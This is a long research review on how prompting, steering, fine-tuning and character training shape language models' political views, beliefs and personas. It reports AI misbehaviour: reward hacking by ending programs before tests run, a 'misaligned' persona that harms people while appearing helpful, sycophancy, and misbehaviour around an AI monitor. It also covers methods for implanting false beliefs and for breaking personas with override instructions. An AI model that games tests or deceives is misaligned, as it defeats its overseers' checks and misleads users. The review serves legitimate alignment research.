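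Much of that correlation could come from party membership alone. Suppose the two parties are equal in size and every Republican is to the right of every Democrat, which is roughly true of that Congress. A probe that identified each politician's party but ordered its members randomly would still reach a rank correlation of 0.75. Perfect ordering within the parties would add the remaining 0.25. On these assumptions, an overall correlation of 0.85 means a correlation of only about 0.4 within each party. The probes therefore seem to detect degrees of conservatism, but much less well than they detect party.

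The models had probably also seen DW-NOMINATE scores in their training text, and might have memorised them. To test this, Kim and colleagues applied the same probes, without retraining, to prompts about 400 news outlets that politically balanced panels had rated from left to right. The probes' predictions correlated with the panels' ratings at 0.80, 0.76 and 0.72. Memorised scores for politicians could not have produced this result. However, a probe that only sorted the outlets into a left half and a right half would again reach a correlation of about 0.75.

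### Whose slant does the probe detect?

Kim and colleagues also ran a probe over essays as a model wrote them, word by word. In a Mistral essay that gave both sides of the immigration debate, the probe read liberal where the essay reported that supporters see many benefits, and conservative where it reported opponents' worries. The researchers describe this as detecting the stance a model implicitly adopts, but the essay attributed each view to the people who hold it. A probe that tracks whose view the text is presenting would give the same readings on a neutral encyclopedia article. The prompts used to train the probe have the same limitation, since they asked the model to imitate politicians and never asked what it would choose itself.

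A probe can also detect topic instead of stance. If its left-wing training examples were mostly about trade unions and its right-wing ones mostly about border security, it could separate them perfectly by subject, and would then classify a right-wing attack on unions as left-wing. Researchers can address this by training and testing the probe on pairs of statements that take opposing positions on the same subject. Hu, Yang and colleagues use contrasting political statements in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025). They also warn that a single left–right axis can confound distinct political concepts, so they learn a separate direction for each of several political dimensions.

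### What steering adds

Even a probe that detects stance might be reading a by-product that has no influence on what the model writes. Kim and colleagues tested for influence by adding the probe's own direction to the activations while the model was writing:

a′ = a + ασw

Here σ is the usual spread of the head's activations, and α sets the strength and direction of the push, with positive values towards conservatism. They applied this push to between 16 and 96 of the most predictive heads and collected 1,134 essays on nine issues, including abortion, immigration and gun control. GPT-4o rated the slant of each essay, and on a sample its ratings agreed closely with those of ten human raters. Essays tended to be more conservative at higher values of α in all three models, with correlations of 0.61 for Llama and just under 0.4 for the other two. Values of α above 30 or below −30 made the text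 incoherent.

This is much better evidence than prediction alone, because it shows that the direction can affect the output. It doesn't show how much the unaltered model relies on that direction. To find that out, a tester would have to remove the political component from the activations and see whether the model's usual slant disappeared. The direction also affects more than political stance, since the models wrote much longer essays on gun control and climate change when pushed to the left.

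A probe may work best in layers where steering has little effect. Kim and colleagues found that interventions in the middle-to-last layers had almost no effect, yet the best probe for Vicuna used a head in layer 24 of 32. Cintas and colleagues, cited by Bućan and colleagues, located liberal and conservative personas mainly in the final third of the layers. The model's answer may already be determined by that point, in which case a probe there would detect the result of a political judgment rather than its source.

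Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, steered a model along directions that predicted DW-NOMINATE scores and gave it several political tasks. The effects carried over well to detecting political bias in text but less well to simulating voters' preferences. Steering along a direction that represented something like the model's political values should affect every task in which politics matters. Zhang concludes that models encode ideology in several partly separate structures. If so, one probe cannot summarise a model's politics, and an intervention could change one structure without changing the others.

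### What a system prompt does to the activations

A persona in the system prompt changes the text that the model processes, so it is bound to change the activations somewhat. Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, measured how much. They put 100 questions to each of 17 models under 20 different system prompts and again with no system prompt. At every layer, they compared the activations with and without the prompt, using a measure called centered kernel alignment (CKA):

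CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y are tables of activations under the two conditions, with one row for each word or fragment of the input. The researchers first subtract each table's average row from all its rows. The double bars stand for the size of a table, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In effect, CKA measures how closely the pattern of similarities between words' activations under one condition matches the pattern under the other. It runs from 0 for no match to 1 for a complete match.

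Usama and Chang counted a layer as changed if its CKA fell below 0.95. In the 14 smaller models, prompts that assigned a persona changed 50% of the layers on average, and prompts that set an output format changed 45%. Safety instructions changed only 7%, about the same as near-empty prompts such as a request to be helpful. Across all 17 models, those with a larger share of changed layers produced text that varied more from one prompt to another (rank correlation 0.76).

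More varied text is not evidence of changed values. The researchers measured variety with ROUGE-L, which counts how many words two texts share in the same order. By that measure, "I support the new tax" and "I oppose the new tax" are very similar. The same recommendation written in plain prose and in Shakespearean verse would be very different. The four personas were a Shakespearean actor, a Python programmer, a grumpy old man and a kindergarten teacher, none of them political. The researchers did check that the changed layers influence the output, but they did so by measuring how much code appeared in answers to programming questions.

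CKA can also miss changes that matter. It subtracts the average row, so adding the same vector to every word's activations in a layer would leave that layer's CKA at exactly 1. This weakens Usama and Chang's conclusion that models register safety instructions without acting deeply on them. Simple classifiers could identify the type of system prompt from the activations at every layer with at least 85% accuracy, so each layer carried that information. Usama and Chang also cite evidence that refusals depend on a single direction, and a uniform shift along it could change many answers with hardly any effect on CKA.

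For political values, the direction of a change matters more than its size. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B a one-line instruction to respond as either a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican. They built axes from the activations for pairs of opposite words and measured where 9,493 common words fell on them. With no system prompt, a word's position between liberal and conservative had almost no correlation with its position between good and bad (0.02). Words nearer the liberal end were also nearer the good end under the liberal persona (0.75), as were words nearer the conservative end under the conservative persona (0.79).

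This reorganisation also affected the model's judgments. The researchers steered the model along one axis, such as soft–hard, and recorded how its ratings changed on another, such as good–bad. When the model played the liberal, the relations between axes under the liberal persona predicted these side effects better than those under the conservative persona (0.59 against 0.44), and the reverse held when it played the conservative (0.74 against 0.57). The difference between the two personas was similar in seven other models. It also resembled the difference between simpler language models trained separately on liberal and conservative texts.

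Kozlowski and colleagues then trained probes for truth and morality on uncontroversial statements, with no persona, and applied them to contested ones. Depending on the probe, the median probability that a typical conservative moral stance was acceptable was 67% to 97% under the conservative persona and 3% to 21% under the liberal one. The probes remained accurate on uncontroversial statements under both personas, except for one truth probe whose accuracy fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative persona.

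These probes read the activations before the model began its reply, and they gave the persona's verdict rather than the default one. That counts against the simplest version of the mask idea, in which a persona changes only the final wording. A default verdict might still exist in earlier layers, since the personas' patterns appeared only about halfway through the model. Also, a probe trained on uncontroversial statements might have learned to detect either what is true or what the current character would affirm, because the two are the same for those statements. The same doubt applies to truth probes in experiments on implanted facts.

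Even a complete reversal in a probe's reading under a persona is not a disposition change in the model. Write h_θ(s, x) for the activations that weights θ produce from instructions s and question x. The shift in the reading of a probe w is then:

- for a new prompt, w · h_θ(s₁, x) − w · h_θ(s₀, x)
- for a fine-tune, w · h_θ′(s₀, x) − w · h_θ(s₀, x)

The first shift affects only inputs that contain the new prompt, because the weights are the same in both terms. The second comes from new weights, so it can appear on any input, including one with no instructions.

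### Measuring what training moved

A tester can measure how far fine-tuning moved a particular trait by comparing the original and fine-tuned models' activations along one direction. Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, provide such directions for character traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method uses a plain-language description of the trait to obtain two contrasting groups of activations. The persona vector is the average of one group minus the average of the other. Developers can add it to a running model as an alternative to training a character, or use it to monitor the trait.

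To apply the vector to a fine-tune, the tester puts the same questions to the original and the altered model, averages each model's activations (h̄) and measures the difference along v:

shift = (h̄_θ′ − h̄_θ) · v / ‖v‖

Suppose a model's activations were only two numbers, which averaged (4, 1) when it flattered the user and (1, 1) when it didn't. The persona vector for flattery would be the difference, (3, 0), which has a length of 3. If fine-tuning moved the model's average from (2, 1) to (3, 3), the shift along that vector would be 1, a third of the distance between the two averages. The change in the second number doesn't count because that number averages 1 whether or not the model flatters the user.

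A developer could use such a shift to predict that a fine-tuned model will flatter users more, before anyone reads its answers. The prediction is useful only if larger shifts have gone with more flattery across many fine-tunes, and if the vector represents the same thing in both models. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compared six methods of preference training, which teaches a model to produce the kinds of response people prefer. Two of them, PPO and SimPO, largely preserved the model's internal geometry. DPO and ORPO often rotated or weakened its features, and the effects also depended on the model. In the flattery example, if the vector rotated towards the second number, the old vector would miss part of the change. Recalculating the vector in the fine-tuned model and comparing it with the original would reveal the problem.

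Preference training may also change something other than what its designers intended. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) reports an experiment in which a small model, Gemma 2 2B, learned from preference data by adjusting features that researchers can interpret. The training relied more on features of style and presentation than on concepts such as honesty. The method was unusual, so ordinary fine-tuning may behave differently, but the result is a reason to check whether a "conservative" fine-tune has changed more than the model's tone.

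### Bypassed or removed?

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour and still leave in place the mechanism that produced the old behaviour. The best-known evidence comes from *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024), a study of toxic language in GPT-2 medium, a small and already old model. Each of the thousands of neurons in a layer has a key, which determines the activations it responds to, and a value, which it adds to the activations when it responds. The researchers used a toxicity probe to find neurons whose values made insults and obscenities more likely.

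The researchers then trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred response in each pair relative to the other. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The toxic neurons and every other part of the model were almost unchanged, but tiny changes across the earlier layers together moved the activations away from the region where the toxic neurons respond. When the researchers made seven of the model's 98,304 neurons, all of them toxic ones, respond more readily by multiplying their keys by ten, toxicity returned to 0.458.

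Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the analysis on GPT-2 medium and three newer models, and found the explanation incomplete. They took each original model and set its most toxic neurons to the activity levels they had after DPO. This reproduced 2.5% to 24% of the reduction in toxicity, with the highest figure in GPT-2. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons. A little over half came to contribute less to toxicity and the others more, for a net reduction. When Yang and colleagues copied the shifts of all the neurons whose contribution had fallen, toxicity fell further than under DPO in two models and almost as far in the other two.

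The later study therefore revises the explanation of how DPO works but supports the claim that it removes very little. In all four models, the neurons' values were nearly identical before and after training. Both studies looked at toxic language, and neither shows that a political slant would survive training in the same way.

It is also unclear how much the surviving components matter. Someone with access to the weights can edit any model into producing insults, so restoring toxicity in GPT-2 with an edit does not prove that the trained model was still disposed to it. The small size of the edit is better evidence. If a company claims to have trained a political slant out of a model, a tester could look for the smallest edit or the shortest further training that brings the slant back, then compare that with what it takes to produce the same slant in a similar model that never had it.

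## Implanted beliefs: prompting, editing and training compared

Training can suppress a behaviour while leaving most of its old mechanism in place. Installing a new belief or value might be just as superficial. The fullest published test of this used factual beliefs, not values. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false facts in language models by prompting, by editing the weights directly and by fine-tuning. They then measured belief depth, which is how much an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training.

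They judge depth by three criteria. Generality means the model uses the fact in tasks only indirectly related to it. Robustness means the model still accepts the fact after scrutinizing it and after others argue against it. Internal representation means the model's activations for the false statement resemble its activations for true ones. These criteria overlap with the tests for a changed disposition but omit persistence through further training.

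The researchers used 24 false facts at four levels of plausibility, because a falsehood should be harder to implant the more of the model's knowledge it contradicts.

| Grade | Example of a false fact | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| After the training cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing in the training text |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | News reports, but no basic knowledge |
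| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge, on inspection |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

Each fact came with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it is true, because a falsehood on its own leaves too many of its consequences unspecified. Given only the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, for instance, the model would have to infer whether the length of the year had changed too.

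### Three ways to implant a fact

For the prompting method, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 system prompts for each fact, making each as convincing as it could. To choose among them, the researchers showed the model full descriptions of the true and the false world and asked which was real. They kept the prompt that most often led it to choose the false one, so the other methods were compared with a strong prompt.

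The researchers used AlphaEdit for direct editing, which treats part of the weights as a store of associations. It finds the activations that represent a subject, such as the best temperature for baking a cake, and changes the weights so that those activations lead to 450°F instead of 350°F. AlphaEdit handles one short association at a time, so the researchers had to break each description into single sentences. This worked badly for complicated stories because a sentence such as "The amendment passed by 52% to 48%" doesn't identify the amendment, and adding the missing context made the activations that the method has to find less distinct.

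The training method, synthetic document fine-tuning, uses documents that treat the fact as common knowledge. A language model wrote 40,000 of them for each fact, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers, each about 500 tokens (words or fragments of words) long. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained the target model on both. They also put a tag at the start of every synthetic document, so that the model would learn to bring up the subject mainly after the tag. Without the web pages and the tag, models often mentioned the implanted subject where it didn't belong. For example, a model trained on a false history of the drug Relyvrio might mention the drug when giving advice on writing a novel. Adding the web pages and the tag reduced this problem but did not eliminate it.

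### Using the fact elsewhere

Most of the experiments used Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. To test generality, Slocum and colleagues gave it three kinds of task, which they illustrate with the false fact that cakes bake at 450°F:

- a practical task, such as writing code for a smart oven
- a question about a consequence, such as which heat-safety rules a commercial bakery needs
- a rough numerical estimate, such as bakeries' annual spending on equipment maintenance, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out

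Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers discarded ambiguous responses. The prompted and document-trained models used most of the false facts in all three kinds of task, though less reliably when the fact was egregious. The edited models usually did not. One false fact was that traders unconsciously place orders at prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. When a user asked whether a finance degree should include more psychology, the prompted and document-trained models recommended it and cited the invented research. The edited model discussed both options and did not mention Fibonacci.

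A good prompt can therefore affect much more than a model's answers to direct questions, and fine-tuning doesn't always do so. The researchers kept the number of training documents at 40,000 but made them less varied, in the extreme case using only paraphrases of the original description. Models trained on paraphrases answered direct questions about the fact just as well, but were much less likely to apply it in indirect tasks. Fine-tuning a model on thousands of rewordings of one political statement could likewise produce a model that repeats the statement but seldom acts on it.

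The size of the change to the weights also doesn't indicate how deeply a belief is implanted. The smallest kind of update the researchers tried changes each weight matrix along a single direction, and even this implanted facts reliably when they repeated the training ten times.

### Holding the fact under challenge

Prompting and training gave very different results when the models were challenged. One false claim was that Kansas voters had approved an amendment removing abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022, by 52% to 48%. They had rejected it. In one test, the models were told that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and what they really believed. The document-trained model repeated that the amendment had passed, while the prompted model answered that it had failed.

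In another test, the researchers attributed the false answer to a different model and asked each model what was wrong with it. The prompted model identified the error and gave the correct result, that 59% had voted against the amendment. The document-trained model made a confused remark about a six-week abortion ban and repeated the false result. The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4 argue against the false result for four turns. By the end, the prompted model had conceded that its account had problems but had not fully withdrawn it. The document-trained model defended the result with details about rural turnout from its training documents.

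Across the 24 facts, document-trained models mostly kept the implanted belief, except for some of the egregious facts, while prompted models often gave it up. The first test may be unfair to prompting, because its instruction to answer from real belief, "not what you were taught", can override an earlier instruction, in which case the test compares two prompts. However, prompted models also often abandoned the false fact in the debate, which contained no such instruction.

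Higher stakes had a similar effect. When a wrong answer would have caused real harm, models that the researchers had told to pretend a false fact was true reverted to the truth much more often than models trained on documents, at least for subtle and before-cutoff facts. Longer reasoning made little difference. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, on six false facts and had it reason for up to 1,200 tokens. It changed its position in at most about 10% of its reasoning. Slocum and colleagues point out that its training may never have taught it to question its own beliefs, so future models may behave differently.

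The trained beliefs also had clear limits. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Document-trained models often gave up their implanted beliefs when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the true facts. This is weak evidence that the beliefs were shallow, because a search that returned the false account swayed the unaltered model about as much.

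### Ordinary and adversarial truth probes

Slocum and colleagues trained a truth probe on 200 general-knowledge questions with true and false answers. The probe takes the activations a at the end of a statement and calculates

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · a + b))

where training sets the coefficients w and the constant b. The researchers then gave the probe pairs of statements about each implanted fact. An implant counted as successful only if the probe reversed both verdicts, for example by giving "cakes bake at 450°F" a probability above one half and "cakes bake at 350°F" a probability below it.

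By this measure, prompting worked about as well as training. Both reversed the probe's classification of most facts, except the most egregious. But the prompted beliefs, unlike the trained ones, gave way when challenged, so an ordinary probe classifying a belief as true does not show that the belief is robust. This supports the suspicion, already raised by Kozlowski and colleagues' results with political personas, that such probes detect what a model will affirm in its current context.

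Adversarial probes are a harder test because the researchers train them to tell the implanted falsehoods from true statements. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 subjects about which they implanted nothing. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 subjects, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each subject. Without the implanted true facts, a probe could succeed just by recognising material from synthetic documents.

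These probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods. They missed only document-trained facts, including all of those from after the training cutoff and three of the five from before it. The three from before the cutoff are the more impressive result, since a fact from after it has no earlier knowledge to displace.

A probe may be able to distinguish an implanted claim from true statements even if the model believes the claim. When the researchers examined one adversarial probe, they found that it was responding to features for hypothetical situations and for how normal a text seemed. The synthetic documents also used words of surprise more often than ordinary web pages did, so the probe may partly have been detecting that a claim was surprising, and people can believe claims that surprise them.

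### Pretence and hosted training

Fine-tuning can also teach a model to play a part. Slocum and colleagues put a warning at the top of every training document that its contents were false. This weakened belief in the egregious facts but had little effect on the others. They then trained models on conversations with a system prompt that called the facts false and told the model to pretend they were true. Once they removed that prompt, the models no longer showed the belief. The researchers suggest that training had changed how the models play a role but not how they ordinarily answer. A company that trains a model to act as a conservative commentator could likewise change only how it plays that role, and would have to test the model outside the role to find out.

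The researchers also fine-tuned models in OpenAI's closed GPT-4.1 series to treat the false facts as true. They used conversations instead of documents because the documents did not suit the format OpenAI's training service accepts. The models' answers agreed strongly with the implanted facts, and the largest model's answers agreed most strongly. Customers therefore may not need open weights to implant a belief if the company offers fine-tuning and permits the content.

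### A belief that failed to guide later training

A belief that passes these tests may still fail to influence what the model learns next. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, studied this using reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. Models that learn to reward hack, like models trained on other narrow harmful data, can start to misbehave in unrelated ways. A known remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training saying that reward hacking is acceptable. Jose and Stastny asked whether a belief implanted before this training would give the same protection.

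Researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws in their tests. The model then passed tests of generality and robustness adapted from an earlier study, and judged its own cheating more favourably. The researchers next trained it on 103 programming problems using reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The problems' tests contained errors, but the model could pass them by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran.

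The researchers scored misbehaviour by averaging ten measures, such as whether the model would frame a colleague for a legal violation, with higher scores meaning more misbehaviour. Five training runs without the documents ended with scores between 0.25 and 0.36, and four runs with them ended between 0.37 and 0.55, so the supposedly protective belief was associated with more misbehaviour. Nine runs can be split into groups of four and five in 126 ways, and no other split gives a difference this large, so the probability of this result would be 1/126, or about 0.008, if the documents had no effect. Inoculation prompting kept scores close to those of models that never learned to cheat.

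Part of the difference existed before the reinforcement learning, because the documents alone made the model more likely to misbehave in a test about an AI monitoring system. The difference remained when the researchers left that test out (p = 0.016).

In a second experiment, synthetic documents did influence later learning. About 19,000 documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. After the same reinforcement learning, the model trained on them gave many more answers based on consequences to ethical questions, while a model that had not read them hardly changed. Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents, at the scale they tested, can create a new association but do not easily override an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character that a model learns from ordinary text.

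Another possible explanation is the inoculation prompt's additional instruction, "Your only goal is to pass the tests," which makes cheating a form of obedience. The documents gave the model a good opinion of reward hacking but no such instruction, so even a sincerely held belief might not have protected it. The experiment used one model and one set of problems, and cannot settle which explanation is right. On either explanation, though, good results on behavioural tests of belief did not predict the effect of later training.

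### A measured retention ratio

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, measured how well a trained belief carries over to other settings. They worked from the theory behind cognitive behavioural therapy, Aaron Beck's idea that one core belief about the self shapes a person's immediate thoughts, coping, attention and explanations of events. They trained copies of ten open-weight models on about 340 short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. Each copy learned the reactions of a speaker with one of six beliefs about themselves: that they are worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these.

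The training covered only immediate thoughts. The researchers gave the models a questionnaire in which each situation had six replies, one for each belief, and counted the reply with the highest probability per token as the model's choice. On questions about coping, attention and other matters outside the training, the models chose the reply for each belief 16.7% of the time on average before training. After training, they chose the reply for the trained belief 31% to 41% of the time.

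All the training used a system prompt that cast the model as an ordinary person talking with a counsellor. The researchers repeated the questionnaire with no system prompt and with one that described the model as a helpful assistant. They then divided the shift in each of these settings by the shift under the counselling prompt. The resulting retention ratio, R, ranged from 0.44 to 0.88 across the models and settings. At those ratios, a belief that gained 20 percentage points under the counselling prompt would keep 8.8 to 17.6 of those points in the other settings.

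Another ratio in the study compares kinds of question within the same setting. It divides the shift on untrained kinds of question by the shift on immediate thoughts, and ranged from 0.70 to 1.38. The two ratios can be multiplied because the researchers calculated R on the untrained kinds of question. For example, a model that kept 0.8 of its shift across kinds of question and half of that across settings would keep 0.4 of the original shift when both changed. The 1.38 probably partly reflects the small sample. Only 12 questions covered immediate thoughts, so the denominator for that model is based on a net gain of 12 choices out of 72.

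The beliefs also changed what models did on unrelated tasks. On factual questions that both versions could answer correctly, models trained to react as incapable chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as models trained to react as capable. Few of the training replies contained that phrase, so simple imitation probably doesn't explain the difference. Wu and colleagues reproduced 14 of 16 such effects by putting the beliefs in a prompt instead. This agrees with the finding from false facts that a prompted belief can spread widely while the prompt is present.

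The study did not test whether the beliefs survive contrary evidence or a long conversation. "Belief" may also be the wrong word. The researchers measured how probable each reply was after the bare request "Say something" and subtracted this from the reply's questionnaire score. In Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced the shift from about 22 points to 6, and the shift no longer favoured the trained belief over similar ones. Much of the change therefore seems to be a readiness to say certain things in any context.

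### From facts to values

The experimental designs used to study implanted beliefs also work fairly well for values. A tester can implant a value with a prompt or with varied documents, look for it in tasks that never mention it, and argue with the model afterwards. The results carry over less well, because values can't be checked against the truth the way false facts can.

The debates about false facts worked by exposing contradictions. A model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F was also trained on many recipes that give 350°F, but no collection of recipes or measurements contradicts a preference for equality over growth. Testers have no agreed list of correct values, even if, as some philosophers hold, values can be mistaken. An implanted value might therefore survive a debate only because nothing in the model's knowledge refutes it. It might also give way sooner than a fact would,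 if the model treats values as matters of opinion and defers to the user. A better challenge would set the implanted value against the model's other values, so that acting on it meant sacrificing one of them.

Truth probes have no direct equivalent for values, because they learn from statements already labelled true or false. A tester could instead train a probe on judgments the original model accepts and judgments it rejects. For an adversarial test, the tester could implant some values the model already had and some it lacked, then check whether a probe could tell the two groups apart.

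Implanted facts can also change a model's choices without changing its values. The model that sets the oven to 450°F is still trying to bake a good cake. Similarly, a model that came to believe that a higher minimum wage eliminates no jobs might start to recommend one out of the same concern for workers that had made it cautious. A test for changed values has to state the consequences of each option, so that only the weight the model gives them can differ.

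The influence of a model's existing beliefs may be the finding that carries over best to values. The less probable a false fact was under the original model, the less well training implanted it, and Jose and Stastny's documents failed where they had to overcome an existing association. The belief in their experiment, that cheating on tests is compatible with good behaviour, is also closer to a value than beliefs about cakes or gravity are. If political values follow the same pattern, it should be easier to give a model a view on a question where it has been neutral than to reverse a judgment it already makes. Neither study tried this with political values, and Slocum and colleagues note that they did not test normative beliefs.

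## Trained characters compared with prompted ones

The experiments on implanted beliefs did not extend to values, but Anthropic and OpenAI already train something close to values, which they call character. Both companies train their assistants towards chosen traits, and neither has published its full method. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) built what they believe is the first public method for this kind of training. They trained eleven personas into three small open-weight models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) and compared the results with the same personas produced by a system prompt or by activation steering.

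### Writing a character into the weights

Each persona starts as a constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements. The humorous constitution includes a willingness to tease people gently, and the sycophantic one includes a habit of dropping any disagreement with the user. Eight personas are mainly styles of conversation. The other three have more to do with values: "flourishing" puts the good of humanity first, "loving" cares for all living beings, and "misaligned" enjoys harming people while appearing helpful.

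Next, a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, acts as the teacher. Its system prompt contains the constitution and instructions to embody it, and it answers a large set of questions. The model being trained, the student, answers the same questions without those instructions. Direct preference optimisation, the method that reduced toxic language in GPT-2, then trains the student to make the teacher's answers more probable relative to its own.

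The training data leave out the teacher's system prompt, so the student learns to answer in character without being told to. The teacher supplies samples from p_φ(y | s₁, x), where φ is the teacher's weights and s₁ contains the constitution. Training moves the student's p_θ′(y | s₀, x) towards these samples, where s₀ does not contain the constitution. The prompt's effect on the teacher thus becomes part of the student's weights.

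In the last stage, which Maiya and colleagues call introspection, the student receives the constitution in its system prompt and writes about itself. It writes 1,000 responses to each of ten requests, such as a letter to an earlier version of itself or an encyclopedia-style biography. It also holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers then remove the constitution and fine-tune the student on all 12,000 texts to teach it details of the character that the constitution leaves out. In one biography, the nonchalant version of Llama said its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

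An anecdote suggests that the introspection stage adds something to what the model learns from the teacher. When asked for a haiku, the original Llama nearly always wrote about subjects like winter or moonlight. The humorous version still wrote about snow after learning from the teacher, but after the introspection stage it compared its thoughts to popcorn.

### Constitutions as training documents

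Maiya and colleagues describe the constitution that Anthropic published in 2023 as a set of instructions for choosing the better of two responses, concerned more with content than with manner. In open character training, the constitution instead guides the writing of the training texts, first by the teacher and then by the student. The researchers leave the constitution itself out of the training data.

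A developer can also train a model directly on text that describes the character. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post by three Anthropic researchers, cites an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although the training had contained no examples of it doing so. The post also cites Tice and colleagues, who found that adding descriptions of well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems to a model's original training text made the finished assistant behave better or worse.

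Marks and colleagues likewise describe Anthropic's current constitution for its model Claude as partly an attempt to create a new archetype of an AI assistant, which later training then draws out, so the document helps make Claude what it is. They also note that text about earlier chatbots seems to influence the personas of current ones. A published constitution could therefore affect other companies' models if those companies collect it from the web for training.

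A constitution only describes what a developer is aiming for, so someone has to test the model to find out whether the training worked. Jose and Stastny used documents meant to make reward hacking seem acceptable, but these did not override what their model already associated with cheating. A constitution could fail in the same way wherever it conflicts with associations from ordinary text.

### Ranking traits by choice

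Han and colleagues found that models' descriptions of their own personalities were a poor guide to their behaviour, so Maiya and colleagues measured revealed preferences, inferred from what a model does. A system prompt lists two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and tells the model to adopt one of them without saying which. The model then answers an ordinary user's request, and GLM 4.5 Air judges which trait the answer shows. They collected 25,000 judgments across 144 traits, so each trait appeared about 350 times.

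They turned these judgments into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. In the standard formula, the probability that trait A wins against trait B depends on the difference between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Suppose "gentle" has a rating of 1,000 and "blunt" has 1,200. The formula gives "gentle" a 24% probability of winning, from 1/(1 + 10^0.5). If the judge finds that the answer was gentle, "gentle" gains a fixed maximum, say 32 points, multiplied by the 0.76 probability that it would lose. "Blunt" loses the same number of points, about 24, so the ratings become 1,024 and 1,176. If "blunt" had won, as expected, only about 8 points would have moved from "gentle" to "blunt". If character training reversed the original ratings, the probability that "gentle" wins would rise from 24% to 76%.

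Before training, Qwen tended towards methodical and formal traits, Llama towards a colloquial manner, and Gemma towards excitable and even anxious traits. The average rank correlation between the three models' trait ratings rose from 0.44 to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. The ratings also became more spread out, which means that the models' preferences had become stronger. The measure could also distinguish similar characters. The flourishing and loving constitutions both made arrogance less likely, but the flourishing constitution produced a character more concerned with ethics and less inclined to flatter.

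Maiya and colleagues argue that training changed the whole persona, because traits opposed to the constitution fell even though the constitutions mostly describe desired behaviour. But some traits had to fall if the desired ones rose, since every point one trait gains comes from another. The evidence for a broader change is that the traits that fell were mostly the ones a reader of the constitution would expect to fall.

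The agreement between models is also harder to interpret than it looks, because all three learned from the same teacher, GLM, and may have converged on its way of being loving as much as on the constitution. GLM was also the judge, and Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models as judges risks bias and circularity. The judge sees only the finished answer. If a model trained to be loving chose "blunt" but still sounded gentle, the ratings would record a preference when the model had only failed to sound blunt. A tester could check for this by assigning one trait at a time and seeing whether the judge recognises it.

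### Telling a model to drop the act

To test how well the personas held up, Maiya and colleagues gave each model 500 requests and added one of eight instructions meant to break the character. These included instructions to stop role-playing, to respond as its real self, to use a neutral tone, and to answer in the style of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. A separate classifier predicted which of the eleven personas had produced each answer. The researchers scored its predictions with F1, which combines the share of its attributions to a persona that were correct with the share of that persona's answers it identified. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing among eleven equally common personas would score about 0.09.

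Prompted personas often ended up sounding like a generic assistant. Steered personas held up much better in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. Trained personas did best on average across the models, and the full method did better than learning from the teacher alone. Steering may have been at a disadvantage in Qwen, because the researchers had to tune its strength by hand for each model, with settings from 0.7 to 525.

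The comparison with prompting has the same weakness as the test in which Slocum and colleagues told models to disregard what they had been taught. One of the eight instructions is to ignore any previous instructions about style, but only a prompted model has such instructions. The result confirms that the persona no longer depends on a prompt, which the method guarantees if the training works at all.

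The requests for a neutral tone are more informative, but resisting them isn't clearly a success. A user who asks a sarcastic assistant to be neutral is making a reasonable request, and an assistant that stays sarcastic has become less steerable.

A second test contained no instruction to stop. The original model, before any character training, answered the user's first message. The user then wrote "Tell me more", and a character-trained model continued the conversation. The earlier answer makes the model more likely to reply as the generic assistant, so the test measures whether the character reappears without help.

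| Classifier's F1 score on the second answer | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from the teacher only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Full method, with introspection | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

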